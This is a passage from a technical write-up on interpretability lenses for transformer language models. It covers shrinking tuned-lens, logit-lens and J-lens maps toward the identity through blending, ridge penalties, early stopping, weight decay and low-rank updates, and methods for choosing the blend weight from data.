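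The value of c depends on whether the later layers' updates point along h or against it. Updates at right angles to h make the stream longer but leave c at 1. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) argues that updates tend to align with the stream because each layer takes the stream as its input. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that most layers in the first half partly erase the stream's existing content, while those in the second half strengthen it. This suggests a c above 1 in the second half and a lower c in the first, though they compared each update with the stream at its own layer and did not measure c.

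Very long vectors can distort the estimate, because c weights each token by its squared length. Gahtan and colleagues report that in an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the first token's vector reaches 310 times the normal length. In a 128-token passage, that vector would outweigh the other 127 combined by more than 700 to 1, so the first position is best left out.

Using c does not create any new readings. For a lens without an offset and a positive c, the blend (1 − a) Ŵ + a c I gives the same ranking as an ordinary blend with the weight

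a c / (1 − a + a c)

So c is useful for calculating the weight from V and B, or for reusing a weight from another layer or model. Trying every weight and keeping the one that gives the best readout works just as well without c.

### Targets with more to estimate

Other targets can be closer to W*, but most need their own data. The table gives the number of values in each target for vectors of 4,096 entries.

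| Target | Values to estimate | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | none | h is little help in predicting y |
| Identity | none | the later layers add little that h predicts |
| c I | 1 | the later layers stretch every direction equally |
| Diagonal matrix | 4,096 | each coordinate keeps its meaning |
| Rotation | about 8.4 million | directions turn, but lengths and angles stay the same |
| Next layer's map | about 16.8 million | one layer changes little |
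| Related model's map | about 16.8 million | both models use the same coordinates |

**A diagonal matrix** scales each coordinate separately. If each coordinate is fitted on its own, the i-th diagonal entry is E[h_i y_i] / E[h_i²]. This can correct a few extreme coordinates, like the two in Pythia 12B, without distorting the rest, but it cannot move information from one coordinate to another. If the later layers only rotated a plane by 29°, and variance were equal in all directions, the best diagonal matrix would have 0.87 in both diagonal entries and do no better than a scaled identity.

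**A rotation** can follow that kind of turn. The best one is found by taking the singular value decomposition of the matrix of products between the two layers' vectors and setting every singular value to 1. Oskin fitted such a rotation to ordinary token vectors, then applied it to the concept directions. The rotation explained 93% of the directions' arrangement in the next layer, compared with 76% for leaving them unchanged.

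A rotation fits much worse over several layers. Between layers 8 and 11, where the models write most of their answer, the best rotation captured only 38% of the change, and the vectors grew 1.74 times longer, which no rotation can reproduce. A lens has to cross all the remaining layers, so a rotation seems a poor target for most of the network. Gahtan and colleagues also cite work by Razzhigaev and colleagues, in which neighbouring layers matched almost perfectly after a rotation but much less well once the residual part was removed. Much of the apparent success of rotations may therefore come from this residual part, which the identity already includes.

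Rotations have the advantage of preserving the angles between vectors. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) matched sentences between separately trained models of different languages. The nearest match was correct 0.2% of the time with the original vectors and 88.7% of the time after one rotation. More flexible maps had a lower squared error but found fewer correct matches, possibly because they distorted the angles. A lens also ranks candidates by direction, so choosing its target by squared error may give the wrong one.

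**The next layer's map** should be close to W* because only one layer's update separates the two. Belrose and colleagues tested this by applying tuned-lens maps to layers they were not trained on. In Pythia 12B, the maps lost little accuracy on nearby layers, but they lost more when moved from a layer with the extreme coordinates to a layer without them.

The next layer's map also has sampling error. If both fits use the same text, their errors will be nearly the same, because the vectors and the unpredictable part of the later computation are nearly the same. Averaging the two maps doesn't reduce the error they share. Fitting the second map on separate text avoids this but requires more data. A rotation fitted to the same text can have the same problem.

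**A related model's map** works well as a target if one model was fine-tuned from the other. Belrose and colleagues used lenses trained on LLaMA 13B to read Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. On general text, the predictions from these lenses were at most 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's output than those from lenses trained on Vicuna itself, and on conversations they were not significantly worse.

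A lens from a nearby checkpoint of the same training run may be an even better target. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* reports a similarity of 0.987 between two estimates for one checkpoint, made from separate sets of 25 prompts, and 0.974 between checkpoints 1,814 steps apart late in training. The older checkpoint's lens is therefore almost as close as a second estimate from fresh text. If a well-fitted lens for the parent model already exists, it is probably a much better target than the identity.

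This breaks down when the models are trained separately, even if they have the same design. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared nine copies of Pythia-70m that started from different random values. The rotations between their coordinate systems were statistically indistinguishable from random ones. If the same rotation applies at every layer, the maps of two copies still share a multiple of the identity, because changing coordinates doesn't alter it. The rest of each map has a similar size but an unrelated direction, so using one copy's map as a target for another copy would give about twice the squared error of the best c I. Csordás and colleagues matched layers of separately trained Qwen models with linear maps, and the best matches were at the same relative depth. But fitting those maps uses data that could have been used to fit the lens.

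### Vectors that are not the running total

The argument for the identity assumes that h is most of y. Researchers sometimes want to read the output u that a layer's attention or MLP block adds. But u is only a small part of y, so a regression of y on u mostly captures whatever varies together with u, and there is no reason for the result to be close to the identity.

Oskin applied the logit lens to such additions and measured the angle between the resulting word scores and the model's final scores. The angle was between 75° and 96° at every layer for attention blocks. For MLP blocks, it was about 85° through most of the network and fell to about 55° at the end.

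The J-lens is an exception, because a small change in u has the same effect as a small change in the stream it joins. Both therefore have the same Jacobian, and the identity is an equally good target for both. Vectors inside a block usually have a different number of entries from the stream, so a map between the two isn't square and can't be shrunk toward the identity. In Oskin's models, for example, the stream has 768 entries and the vectors inside each MLP block have 3,072.

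The same problem arises in models with several residual streams, such as the family that *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, write the update as

new X = H_res X + H_postᵀ F(H_pre X)

where X has one row per stream, H_res mixes the streams, and the other two matrices combine them for the layer and distribute its output. A map from n streams to one final vector has n times as many columns as rows, so there is no identity matrix to shrink toward.

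*Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (2026) applies a logit lens to each stream separately. This treats each stream as if it were the whole, but Peng and colleagues found that streams with similar contents can differ greatly in importance.

The sum of the streams may be a better choice. The columns of H_res each add up to 1, so mixing leaves the sum unchanged. If the output step reads that sum, its input equals the current sum plus whatever the later layers add, which restores the form y = h + r. This is a derivation that no one appears to have tested on a lens.

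*How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) reports "near-identity mixing" in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, meaning that the small matrix H_res is close to the identity, so the streams stay mostly separate. This is not evidence about whether the later layers leave the vectors unchanged.

### The identity in covariance shrinkage

The best-known use of the identity as a shrinkage target has a different purpose. In 2004 Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf proposed replacing a sample covariance matrix S with

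(1 − δ) S + δ m I

where m is the average variance of the coordinates and δ is a weight estimated from the data. The formula looks like a lens blend, but a covariance matrix describes the shape of a cloud of points. The identity there stands for a cloud that spreads equally in every direction, with no correlation between coordinates. Shrinking toward it corrects the exaggerated spread of the sample's eigenvalues and makes the matrix safe to invert. In a lens, the identity stands for a computation that leaves its input alone.

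Ledoit and Wolf's method could stabilise the inverse in a regression lens, Cov(y, h) Cov(h)⁻¹, but it would not pull the map toward the identity. At δ = 1 the map becomes Cov(y, h)/m, which still contains all the sampling noise in Cov(y, h). The scales m and c also differ, because m depends only on the spread of h, while c depends on how h and y vary together.

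## Penalties that shrink some directions more than others

Ledoit and Wolf's method would add a multiple of the identity only to the covariance matrix that the regression lens inverts. Adding a multiple of the identity to the lens's other factor as well pulls the lens toward the identity, more strongly in some directions of the residual stream than in others.

### Ridge regression toward the identity

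Let H be the matrix whose columns are the middle-layer vectors in the sample, and let Y hold the matching final-layer vectors. (For a lens with an offset, one first subtracts the means.) The regression map R minimises ‖Y − W H‖², the total squared error. Ridge regression adds a penalty on the distance between W and a target, which is usually zero. With the identity as the target, W minimises

‖Y − W H‖² + k ‖W − I‖²

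where ‖ ‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries and k sets the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives

W = (Y Hᵀ + k I)(H Hᵀ + k I)⁻¹

At k = 0 this equals R, and as k grows it approaches I. It can be computed with ordinary ridge software by regressing Y − H (what the later layers add) on H with the usual penalty, then adding the identity to the result.

Now take an eigenvector v of H Hᵀ, with length 1 and eigenvalue s. The eigenvalue is the sum of (v·h)² over the sample, so it measures how heavily the sample uses the direction v. Along this direction,

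W v = s/(s + k) R v + k/(s + k) v

In each direction, the ridge map blends the least-squares fit with the identity, which gets a weight of k/(s + k). Heavily used directions keep almost their fitted values, and rarely used ones stay close to the identity. If the sample has fewer tokens than the vector has entries, s is zero in some directions. Least squares has no unique answer there, but the ridge map leaves those directions unchanged.

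Least squares is also least reliable in the rarely used directions, because the variance of R v is σ²/s, where σ² is the total noise. Let β² be the squared length of (W* − I) v, which is the identity's squared error along v. The earlier formula for the best weight, V/(V + B), then gives

best weight = (σ²/s) / (σ²/s + β²) = k/(s + k), with k = σ²/β²

If the identity is equally wrong in every direction, a single k therefore gives the best weight in all of them. As the sample grows, s grows but this k stays the same, so the identity's share falls.

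Bayes' rule leads to the same penalty. Suppose each entry of W* has a normal prior with variance τ², centred on the matching entry of the identity, and the noise in each of the d coordinates is normal with variance σ²/d. The most probable map given the data is then the ridge map with k = (σ²/d)/τ². *Bigger Is Safer* (2026), a paper on how transformers learn from examples in a prompt, gives the same ratio of noise variance to prior variance for ordinary ridge regression, where the prior is centred on zero.

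### The penalty behind the uniform blend

A small change to the penalty gives the uniform blend instead. Suppose the penalty applies to the change in the vectors rather than the change in the matrix:

‖Y − W H‖² + k ‖(W − I) H‖²

Setting the derivative to zero now gives (1 + k) W H Hᵀ = Y Hᵀ + k H Hᵀ, and therefore

W = (R + k I)/(1 + k)

This is the blend with a = k/(1 + k) in every direction. The new penalty weights heavily used directions more, which cancels the uneven shrinkage of ridge regression. In Bayesian terms, the penalty corresponds to Zellner's g-prior, under which the later layers change rarely used directions more than heavily used ones, with β² proportional to 1/s.

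When k = 10, ridge regression gives the identity a share of 10/110, or 0.09, in a direction with s = 100 and 10/11, or 0.91, in a direction with s = 1. The uniform penalty gives it a share of 0.91 in both.

Which penalty does better depends on how large the identity's error is in each direction. The next table gives each penalty's expected squared error over the sample, beyond that of the best map W*, for σ² = 10 and the best k for each penalty. In the first case, β² is 1 in both directions. In the second, it is 0.505 in the common direction and 50.5 in the rare one, so both directions contribute equally to the identity's error on the vectors.

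| Map | Identity equally wrong in both | Identity much worse in the rare direction |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted map | 20 | 20 |
| Identity | 101 | 101 |
| Best uniform blend | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Best ridge map | 10.0 | 18.3 |

A single blend weight works equally well in both cases, because V and B have the same totals. Ridge regression halves the fitted map's error in the first case but barely reduces it in the second, where the penalty suppresses the large correction needed in the rare direction.

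No lens study seems to have checked which case is closer to a real model. To check, one could compute the squared length of (R − I)v for each eigenvector v, subtract the noise σ²/s, and plot the result against s. A flat line would favour ridge regression, and a curve proportional to 1/s would favour the uniform blend.

Ordinary ridge regression shrinks the map toward zero rather than the identity. As the penalty k grows, the map approaches Y Hᵀ/k. The lens's final normalization removes the factor 1/k, so in the limit the lens applies Y Hᵀ, the products of the two layers' vectors. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) describes this limit for maps that carry J-lens vectors from one model to another. A small penalty lets the map amplify directions in which the first model's vectors vary little, and a large penalty prevents this. In some of the paper's comparisons,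 a large penalty did better on held-out data. A pure rotation then kept 85% of the ridge map's effect when the mapped vectors were used to steer the second model.

For the J-lens, the sampling error along v depends on how much J v varies from text to text, and this error need not follow σ²/s. One could estimate that variance directly and choose a separate weight for each direction, but the formula k/(s + k) has no special justification for the J-lens.

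### Stopping early

Training that starts at the identity and ends before the map has fully fitted the data also leaves a blend. Gradient descent on half the squared error repeats the update

new W = W + η (Y − W H) Hᵀ

where η is the step size. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue s, each step multiplies the remaining distance to R v by 1 − ηs. After t steps, the identity's share is

(1 − ηs)^t

With η = 0.001, the two directions from the example behave as follows.

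| Method | Identity's share, s = 100 | Identity's share, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge, k = 10 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 23 steps | 0.09 | 0.98 |
| 100 steps | 0.00003 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 steps | practically 0 | 0.37 |

The number of steps sets the effective penalty, with k roughly equal to 1/(ηt) for rarely used directions. But early stopping separates the directions more sharply than ridge regression does. After 100 steps, the rare direction is about where ridge regression would leave it, while the common one retains almost no contribution from the identity.

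The most heavily used direction limits the step size, since training diverges if η exceeds 2/s for any direction. A few extreme coordinates, like the two in Pythia 12B, can therefore slow the fit in other directions. With η set to 1/s for the largest eigenvalue, a direction with a ten-thousandth of that eigenvalue would still keep 97.5% of the identity after 250 steps, the length of Belrose and colleagues' training runs. Their optimiser uses momentum, which speeds up slow directions, so this figure overstates the effect for their lenses.

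### From squared error to word probabilities

The tuned lens minimises KL divergence, and this minimisation has no closed-form solution like the ridge formula. But a smooth loss is approximately quadratic near any point, so its curvature there can take the place of s.

Suppose a small change to the map turns input direction v into output direction u. It moves the vector at each token by (v·h) u. The effect on the loss depends on the size of v·h and on how strongly a move along u changes the word probabilities after normalization and unembedding. Call the average curvature from that second part g(u). If the two parts are unrelated across tokens, the curvature of the average loss is about

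c = (s/n) g(u)

where n is the number of tokens. A penalty of (δ/2) ‖W − I‖² then gives the identity a share of roughly δ/(c + δ). Shrinkage now depends on the output direction as well as the input direction, so corrections that barely affect the words stay close to zero. Least squares has no such preference.

Without an offset, the KL loss is also the same for W and 3W, so the penalty determines the scale, since it is smaller for whichever matrix is nearer the identity. Confident predictions add little to the curvature. For a choice between two words, the curvature is proportional to q(1 − q), where q is the lens's probability for one of them. The value of q(1 − q) is 0.25 at even odds and about 0.01 when q is 99%.

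The approximation is weakest in early layers, where the trained map is often far from the identity and the curvature can change a lot between them. Normalization also makes the loss non-convex in W, so training from different starting points may produce different maps. The squared-error formulas are therefore a guide to which corrections stay small in a tuned lens, but they can't be used to calculate its entries.

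### Weight decay in tuned-lens code

As levmckinney's script showed, the tuned lens's software aims weight decay at the identity by training only the deviation, called D here, and not the matrix A of the published formula. The map is then

h + D h + b

Weight decay shrinks D slightly at every step. With plain gradient descent, this is equivalent to adding the penalty (δ/2) ‖W − I‖² to the loss.

*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2024) describes the same residual form. They used pretrained tuned lenses to bring vectors from different layers into a common basis, then had to invert I + D to undo this. Shrinking D also helps with the inversion, because I + D always has an inverse if D makes every vector shorter.

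In contrast, the map in the tutorial for mlxterp, another interpretability library, is W h + b, with W starting at the identity. Early stopping would then bias W toward the identity, but any weight decay on W would still shrink it toward zero, because the starting value does not change the penalty's target.

Belrose and colleagues set the decay to 0.001. Their loss is an average over tokens, so the identity's share under the penalty, δ/(c + δ), does not fall as the number of tokens n grows. The best ridge penalty has a fixed k on the total loss, so its equivalent on the average loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n. A fixed decay therefore biases the fit toward the identity no matter how much data is used.

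The size of this bias depends on the curvature and on how long training lasts. Belrose and colleagues use a learning rate that starts at 1.0 and falls linearly over 250 steps, so the rates sum to about 125. A momentum of 0.9 would multiply this sum by about ten. The table gives the identity's share for three curvatures under these assumptions, ignoring Belrose and colleagues' limit on the size of each gradient.

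| Curvature c | 250 steps, no decay | 250 steps, decay 0.001 | Unlimited steps, decay 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | practically 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.001 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 0.0001 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

By this calculation, early stopping alone keeps the flattest directions near the identity, while weight decay has the most effect on directions with intermediate curvature. No one seems to have measured the curvatures for a real lens, so we don't know how many directions belong in each row.

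Neither form of shrinkage guarantees a good reading. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) trained tuned lenses on the vectors that represent image patches inside a language model, starting from the identity and using the same weight decay of 0.001. GPT-5 judged whether the words from each lens described the patch or the rest of the image. The tuned lens did worse than the logit lens in three of four pairings of a language model with an image encoder. With OLMo-7B and the encoder CLIP, 25.2% of patches were interpretable with the tuned lens, compared with 34.3% with the logit lens. The tuned lens did better in that model's early layers but scored 31 to 44 percentage points lower in layers 24 to 31.

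Sampling error may have contributed, since the 1.15 million training vectors came from only 2,000 images. The lens's training goal may also have been wrong. The image-language models learned to predict caption words, and were not trained to describe each image patch in their final output at that patch's position. A lens that reproduces that output more faithfully can therefore give a less useful description, and more images would not fix this.

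### Low-rank updates

Some newer lenses limit the deviation's rank, which is the number of independent directions it can act on. *OmniLens*, the method that Pettyjohn and colleagues introduced in August 2026, writes the map as

I + (α/r) P Q

where P has r columns, Q has r rows, and α is a fixed constant. Q starts with random values and P with zeros, so training begins at the identity. The low-rank form makes lenses affordable for large models. At a width of 4,096 and r = 64, the two factors have about 3% as many entries as a full matrix.

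Pettyjohn and colleagues tested lenses of nine ranks on GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers and vectors of 768 entries. They trained each lens for 1,000 steps and measured its KL divergence from the model's output on 131,072 held-out tokens. They also recorded how often each lens's top word matched that of a full-rank tuned lens.

| Rank | Final-layer KL | Mean KL over layers | Mean top-word agreement with full-rank lens |
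|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.076 | 1.037 | 47% |
| 8 | 0.055 | 0.799 | 57% |
| 64 | 0.043 | 0.600 | 70% |
| 128 | 0.040 | 0.574 | 75% |
| 384 | 0.036 | 0.539 | 79% |
| Full rank | 0.041 | 0.543 | 100% |

Rank 64 achieves most of the improvement with a sixth of the full matrix's parameters. In the final layer, rank 384 does slightly better than the full-rank lens, but the difference is within the variation between training runs, where the full-rank lens scored from 0.039 to 0.049. Early layers are the hardest to approximate. In layer 0, the rank-64 lens has the same top word as the full-rank lens only 57% of the time, and increasing the rank closes the gap much more slowly there than in late layers.

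The agreement column also shows that the loss only loosely determines the map. The rank-384 and full-rank lenses have almost the same mean KL, but their top words differ about a fifth of the time. Some of this may be ordinary variation between runs, but it suggests that starting points and penalties can affect which words a lens shows even when they hardly affect its mean KL.

### Whether the deviation is really low-rank

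Trimigno, Lombardo and Cagnoni (2026) argue in *Low-Rank Lens for Scalable LLMs Interpretability* that the full-rank maps are close to low-rank. Their lenses also add a low-rank update to the identity, with a rank of about 3% of the model's width. The KL at each layer differs from the full-rank lens's by 0.12 to 0.15 on average, depending on the model family.

Part of their evidence is that most of the full-rank map's energy, the sum of its squared singular values, lies in the top half of its components. This is weak support, because even a large square matrix of independent random numbers has about 89% of its energy in the top half. They also report an effective rank below 3% of the width and a participation ratio near half of it. Both estimate how many directions matter, but under the usual definitions the participation ratio cannot exceed the effective rank, so at least one of them must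 measure something else.

Pettyjohn and colleagues found that the deviation in GPT-2 Small is spread over many directions, though it is more concentrated than noise. Its best rank-64 approximation keeps 59% of the energy, compared with about 27% for a random matrix of the same size. Cutting the trained full-rank deviation down to rank 64 raised the final-layer KL by 54%, while a lens trained at rank 64 from the start came within 7% of the full-rank lens.

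Suppose that, in the example with two directions, the deviation has size 1 in the direction with s = 100 and size 3 in the direction with s = 1. Cutting the matrix to rank one keeps the second direction, because 3 is larger than 1. But the squared effect on the sample's vectors is 100 × 1² = 100 in the first direction and 1 × 3² = 9 in the second. Training at rank one would instead choose the direction that reduces the loss most, which is probably the first.

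The same caution applies to studies that interpret the singular values directly. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, 2026) decomposes the deviation at each layer and uses its strongest input directions to locate the information that predicts the next word. A large singular value means a strong correction, but it can belong to a direction the model rarely uses, where sampling noise is also largest. Multiplying the deviation by the square root of the covariance of h before decomposing it would account for how often the model uses each direction.

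### Shrinkage or a limit on capacity

A rank limit allows a correction of any size in r input directions and leaves all the others exactly at the identity. Ridge regression instead shrinks every direction part of the way toward the identity. Pettyjohn and colleagues set weight decay to zero, so only early stopping limited the size of their lenses' corrections.

In the sweep, held-out KL keeps falling as the rank rises to 384. If the rank limit worked by reducing sampling error, KL should instead start to rise at some point as the lens begins to fit noise. Held-out KL also kept improving with longer training in every run that used the full KL loss. The rank limit therefore seems to have restricted what the lens could learn in this experiment without making the estimate more accurate.

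The experiment had too much data to show a benefit from shrinkage anyway. Its 1,000 steps cover about 262 million tokens, in passages of 1,024. Even if each passage counted as a single example, the earlier formula for a regression lens would give a best shrinkage weight of only about 0.003 when the identity's error equals the noise.

The result could be different with a few thousand examples. A rank-64 matrix of this width has about 94,000 free values, compared with 590,000 for a full matrix, so its sampling error might be much lower. Choosing the 64 directions from the same data would offset some of that reduction. No one seems to have repeated the rank sweep at several sample sizes, which would show whether the best rank rises with more data.

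Weight decay on P and Q would turn the limit into a form of shrinkage. Penalising the squared entries of both factors is equivalent to penalising the sum of the singular values of their product. When all input directions have the same s, this subtracts the same amount from every singular value and sets any that would become negative to zero. The lens would then weaken its strongest corrections and leave every other direction at the identity.

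## Choosing the blend weight from data

The best weight a for a uniform blend and the best penalty k for a ridge map depend on W*, which is unknown. Several methods can estimate these values. Two test candidate values on held-out text, and the others use only the fitting data.

### Measuring the sampling error

For an unbiased fit, the best weight is V/(V + B). As in the James-Stein formula, the observed squared distance from the fitted map to the identity can stand in for V + B, which gives the plug-in rule

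a = V̂ / |Ŵ − I|², capped at 1

where V̂ is an estimate of V. One way to get V̂ is to split the documents at random into two halves and fit a map to each, W1 and W2. A map fitted to half the data has about twice the variance, 2V. The errors of the two maps are independent, so their variances add up in the difference W1 − W2, while W* cancels out. The expected value of |W1 − W2|² is therefore 4V, and

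V̂ = |W1 − W2|² / 4

For the J-lens, which is a plain average over texts, the divisor of 4 is exact. A finer version of the estimate uses every text separately. Ledoit and Wolf (2004), in *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices*, had the same problem with a sample covariance matrix, which is an average of one matrix per observation. They measure how far each of those matrices lies from the average. With N texts, and J_i for the Jacobian averaged over text i, the equivalent for a J-lens is

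V̂ = (sum of |J_i − J|²) / (N(N − 1))

When N = 2, this is the half-sample formula. Ledoit and Wolf divide by N², which makes little difference when N is large. The sum equals the total of |J_i|² minus N|J|², so the fitting code keeps only one extra running total per layer.

Ledoit and Wolf prove that, for covariance matrices, estimating the weight instead of knowing it adds no risk in the limit of many variables and observations. Their simulations suggest that 20 of each are usually enough. The proof requires independent observations. Ostrow and colleagues define the J-lens as an average over positions in texts, and positions in the same text are not independent. Each text should therefore count as one observation when the weight is estimated.

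Published comparisons of split fits tend to report similarities, which are easy to convert to V̂. If W1 and W2 have equal length and cosine similarity s, and all directions count equally, V̂ is (1 − s)/2 times the squared length of either one. Olmo 3 lenses fitted on two sets of 25 prompts had a similarity of 0.987, so V̂ for all 50 prompts is about 0.65% of the squared length. If the deviation from the identity made up half of that squared length, the best weight would be about 0.013.

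Some other convergence checks are less reassuring than they look. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) tracks how much the running average shifts as prompts are added, and reports a final relative shift of about 0.005 for a Qwen lens after 1,000 prompts. If that is the shift from the last prompt alone, the sampling error is about √1000 ≈ 32 times larger, or about 16% of the matrix's length. *JLD* (2026), which fits a Jacobian lens to a vision model, compares two 50-image halves with the full 100-image fit and finds overlaps of 0.935 to 0.963 between their main directions. But the full fit includes both halves, and an average over one half differs from the full average by only half as much as it differs from the other half's average.

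Half-samples work less well for regression lenses, whose variance more than doubles when the sample is halved. Under the Gaussian formula, V̂ would be 28% too high for Yom Din and colleagues' 9,000 examples, and more than three times the correct value for 10,000 tokens with vectors of 4,096 entries.

The plug-in rule also ignores any bias in the fitted map. In the earlier example where the fitted map's bias was at right angles to the identity's error, the best weight stayed at one third with unlimited data, but the plug-in weight would fall to zero.

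### Squared error on held-out text

The second method keeps some documents out of the fit and finds the weight that predicts their final-layer vectors best. For each held-out token, let e = y − Ŵh be the fitted map's error, and let g = h − Ŵh be the step from the fitted map's prediction to the identity's. The blend goes a fraction a of the way along g, so its squared error is

‖e − a g‖² = ‖e‖² − 2a (e·g) + a² ‖g‖²

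Summing over the held-out tokens and setting the derivative to zero gives

a = sum of (y − Ŵh)·(h − Ŵh) / sum of ‖h − Ŵh‖²

The next table applies this to two tokens, using the earlier toy map with rows (0.5, −1) and (0.5, 2).

| h | Ŵh | y | e | g | e·g | ‖g‖² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | (1, 4) | (2, 4) | (1, 0) | (3, −3) | 3 | 18 |
| (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | 1 | 2 |

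The weight is (3 + 1)/(18 + 2) = 0.2. It gives a total squared error of 1.2, compared with 2 for the fitted map and 14 for the identity. The first token alone would give a weight of 1/6, and the second alone would give 1/2. The combined weight is much closer to 1/6 because the two lenses' outputs differ more on the first token.

This method needs little held-out text, because it estimates a single number and every token supplies thousands of coordinates. Suppose the blend's remaining error is about as large as g and spreads evenly over 4,096 coordinates. By a rough calculation, a hundred unrelated tokens would then be enough to estimate a to within about 0.002. If the error and g were both confined to ten directions, the same number of tokens would give a to within about 0.03.

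The resulting weight accounts for both the bias and the variance of the fitted map. It can be negative, which means the map is already too close to the identity. For a J-lens, whose scale depends on convention, one can instead fit y ≈ p Ŵh + q h by least squares and set a = q/(p + q). If neither p nor q is negative and the lens has no offset, this gives the same ranking as the best combination of Ŵh and h. These sums should again exclude the first token of each text, because its vector is very long.

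### KL divergence on held-out text

Squared error also counts errors in directions that barely affect the model's word probabilities, so the third method compares those probabilities directly. It tests, say, 21 weights from 0 to 1. For each weight, it averages the KL divergence from the model's final distribution to the blend's over the held-out tokens. It then keeps the weight with the lowest average.

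Normalization and softmax rule out a closed formula for the best weight, but searching for it takes little compute. The scores for each weight are the weighted average of the two lenses' unnormalized scores, divided under RMSNorm by the root-mean-square of the blended vector, which can be computed from ‖Ŵh‖², ‖h‖² and Ŵh·h. Two multiplications by the unembedding per token are therefore enough for all 21 weights. Without normalization, the divergence would have a single minimum as a function of a. Normalization can create more than one, so trying the whole range is safer than searching downhill from one starting point.

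### Estimates without held-out text

Stein (1981), in *Estimation of the Mean of a Multivariate Normal Distribution*, showed how to estimate the risk of almost any estimate of independent normal means without knowing the means. For a blend whose observed squared distance from the target is S, the estimated risk is

(1 − 2a) V + a² S

The average value of S is V + B, and substituting this for S in the estimated risk gives the true risk, (1 − a)² V + a² B. The estimated risk is lowest at a = V/S, the same weight the plug-in rule gives.

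The idea is more useful for ridge regression, where the best penalty has no such simple formula. Let RSS(k) be the ridge map's squared error on the n fitting tokens, and let p(k) be the sum of s/(s + k) over the eigenvalues s of H Hᵀ. This is the effective number of coefficients per output coordinate, and it falls from d towards zero as k grows. Golub, Heath and Wahba (1979), in *Generalized Cross-Validation as a Method for Choosing a Good Ridge Parameter*, compare two criteria. In the present notation, they are

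unbiased risk estimate = RSS(k)/n − σ² + 2σ² p(k)/n

generalized cross-validation (GCV) = (RSS(k)/n) / (1 − p(k)/n)²

One computes the eigenvalues once, evaluates either criterion for many values of k, and keeps the k that minimizes it. The unbiased estimate needs the noise variance σ², usually estimated as RSS(0)/(n − d), which requires more tokens than vector entries. GCV does not need σ², and Golub and colleagues show that it can sometimes work with fewer tokens than entries.

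Applying the same criteria to the uniform blend means replacing p(k) with (1 − a)d. A short calculation then shows that both have their minimum at the same weight:

a = d σ̂² / ‖(R − I) H‖², where σ̂² = RSS(0)/(n − d)

This version of the plug-in rule estimates the variance from the regression's errors instead of from half-samples. It measures variance on the fitting tokens, where least squares is more stable than on new tokens, so the weight is too low when the sample is small. The next table compares the expected results under the Gaussian formula for d = 4,096 and an identity error equal to the noise.

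| Tokens | Best weight | From half-samples | From the regression's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.41 | 1 (1.34 before the cap) | 0.29 |
| 20,000 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| 100,000 | 0.041 | 0.043 | 0.039 |

Small errors in the weight add little risk, because the extra risk is the squared error times V + B. With 10,000 tokens, a weight of 0.29 gives a risk of 0.43σ², close to the minimum of 0.41σ². The half-sample weight of 1 gives a risk of σ², which is worse than the unblended map's 0.69σ².

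The last method uses the Gaussian prior behind ridge regression. It chooses the k that makes the observed data most probable after averaging over every map the prior allows. This average is called the marginal likelihood. Adapting Golub and colleagues' formula to a map with many outputs, one minimises

n log F(k) + sum of log(1 + s/k)

where F(k) is the lowest value of ‖Y − W H‖² + k ‖W − I‖². A larger k raises the first term, because the map fits the data less closely, and lowers the second, which is a charge for flexibility. For a uniform blend with known noise, maximising the marginal likelihood leads back to the plug-in rule, including the cap at 1.

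This method relies on the prior being roughly right. If the later layers change a few directions heavily and leave the rest alone, a prior that treats all directions equally can give a poor k. Golub and colleagues compared the methods in a small simulation with 21 observations and 10 coefficients that were very hard to tell apart. At the lowest of four noise levels, GCV's prediction error was at most 10% above the best possible in each of four runs, while marginal likelihood's was 23% to 53% above it. Leave-one-out cross-validation had errors tens of thousands of times the best possible. It fails when a single observation carries nearly all the information about a coefficient, because the other observations cannot predict that one. Golub and colleagues stress that the simulation used only one set of inputs and one set of true coefficients.

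### Why whole documents must stay together

Testing the fitted map on single tokens held out of a text makes it look better than it is if the rest of that text was used for fitting, because what the map learned from the other tokens also helps on the held-out ones.

Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples*, calculated the size of this effect for Gaussian data. The measured error is roughly the true error multiplied by 1 − ρ, where ρ measures how well the training examples predict the test example. Suppose any two tokens in a 128-token passage have a correlation of 0.5. Holding out one token and training on the other 127 gives a ρ of about 0.5, so the measured error is about half what it would be on a new passage.

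Halving the error for every weight would not change which weight is chosen. But their full formula has another term, which makes the reduction larger for weak penalties than for strong ones, so holding out single tokens favours too little shrinkage.

GCV has a similar problem because it assumes independent examples. Atanasov and colleagues derive a corrected version, but it requires estimating the correlations between examples and is exact only if the noise is correlated in the same way as the inputs. Marginal likelihood in its usual form also treats every token as independent evidence. Holding out whole documents is simpler.

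The half-sample estimate needs the same precaution. If each text contributes tokens to both halves, the two maps share that text's peculiarities, which cancel in W1 − W2. In the earlier example of a million tokens from 128-token passages, splitting by token would make V̂ almost eight times too small and give a weight of about 0.004 instead of 0.03.

A weight chosen for a map fitted on less data is slightly too high for a map fitted on more. In the example with 100,000 tokens, holding out a fifth of the documents raises the best weight from 0.041 to 0.051, so a map later refitted on all the documents needs a lower weight.

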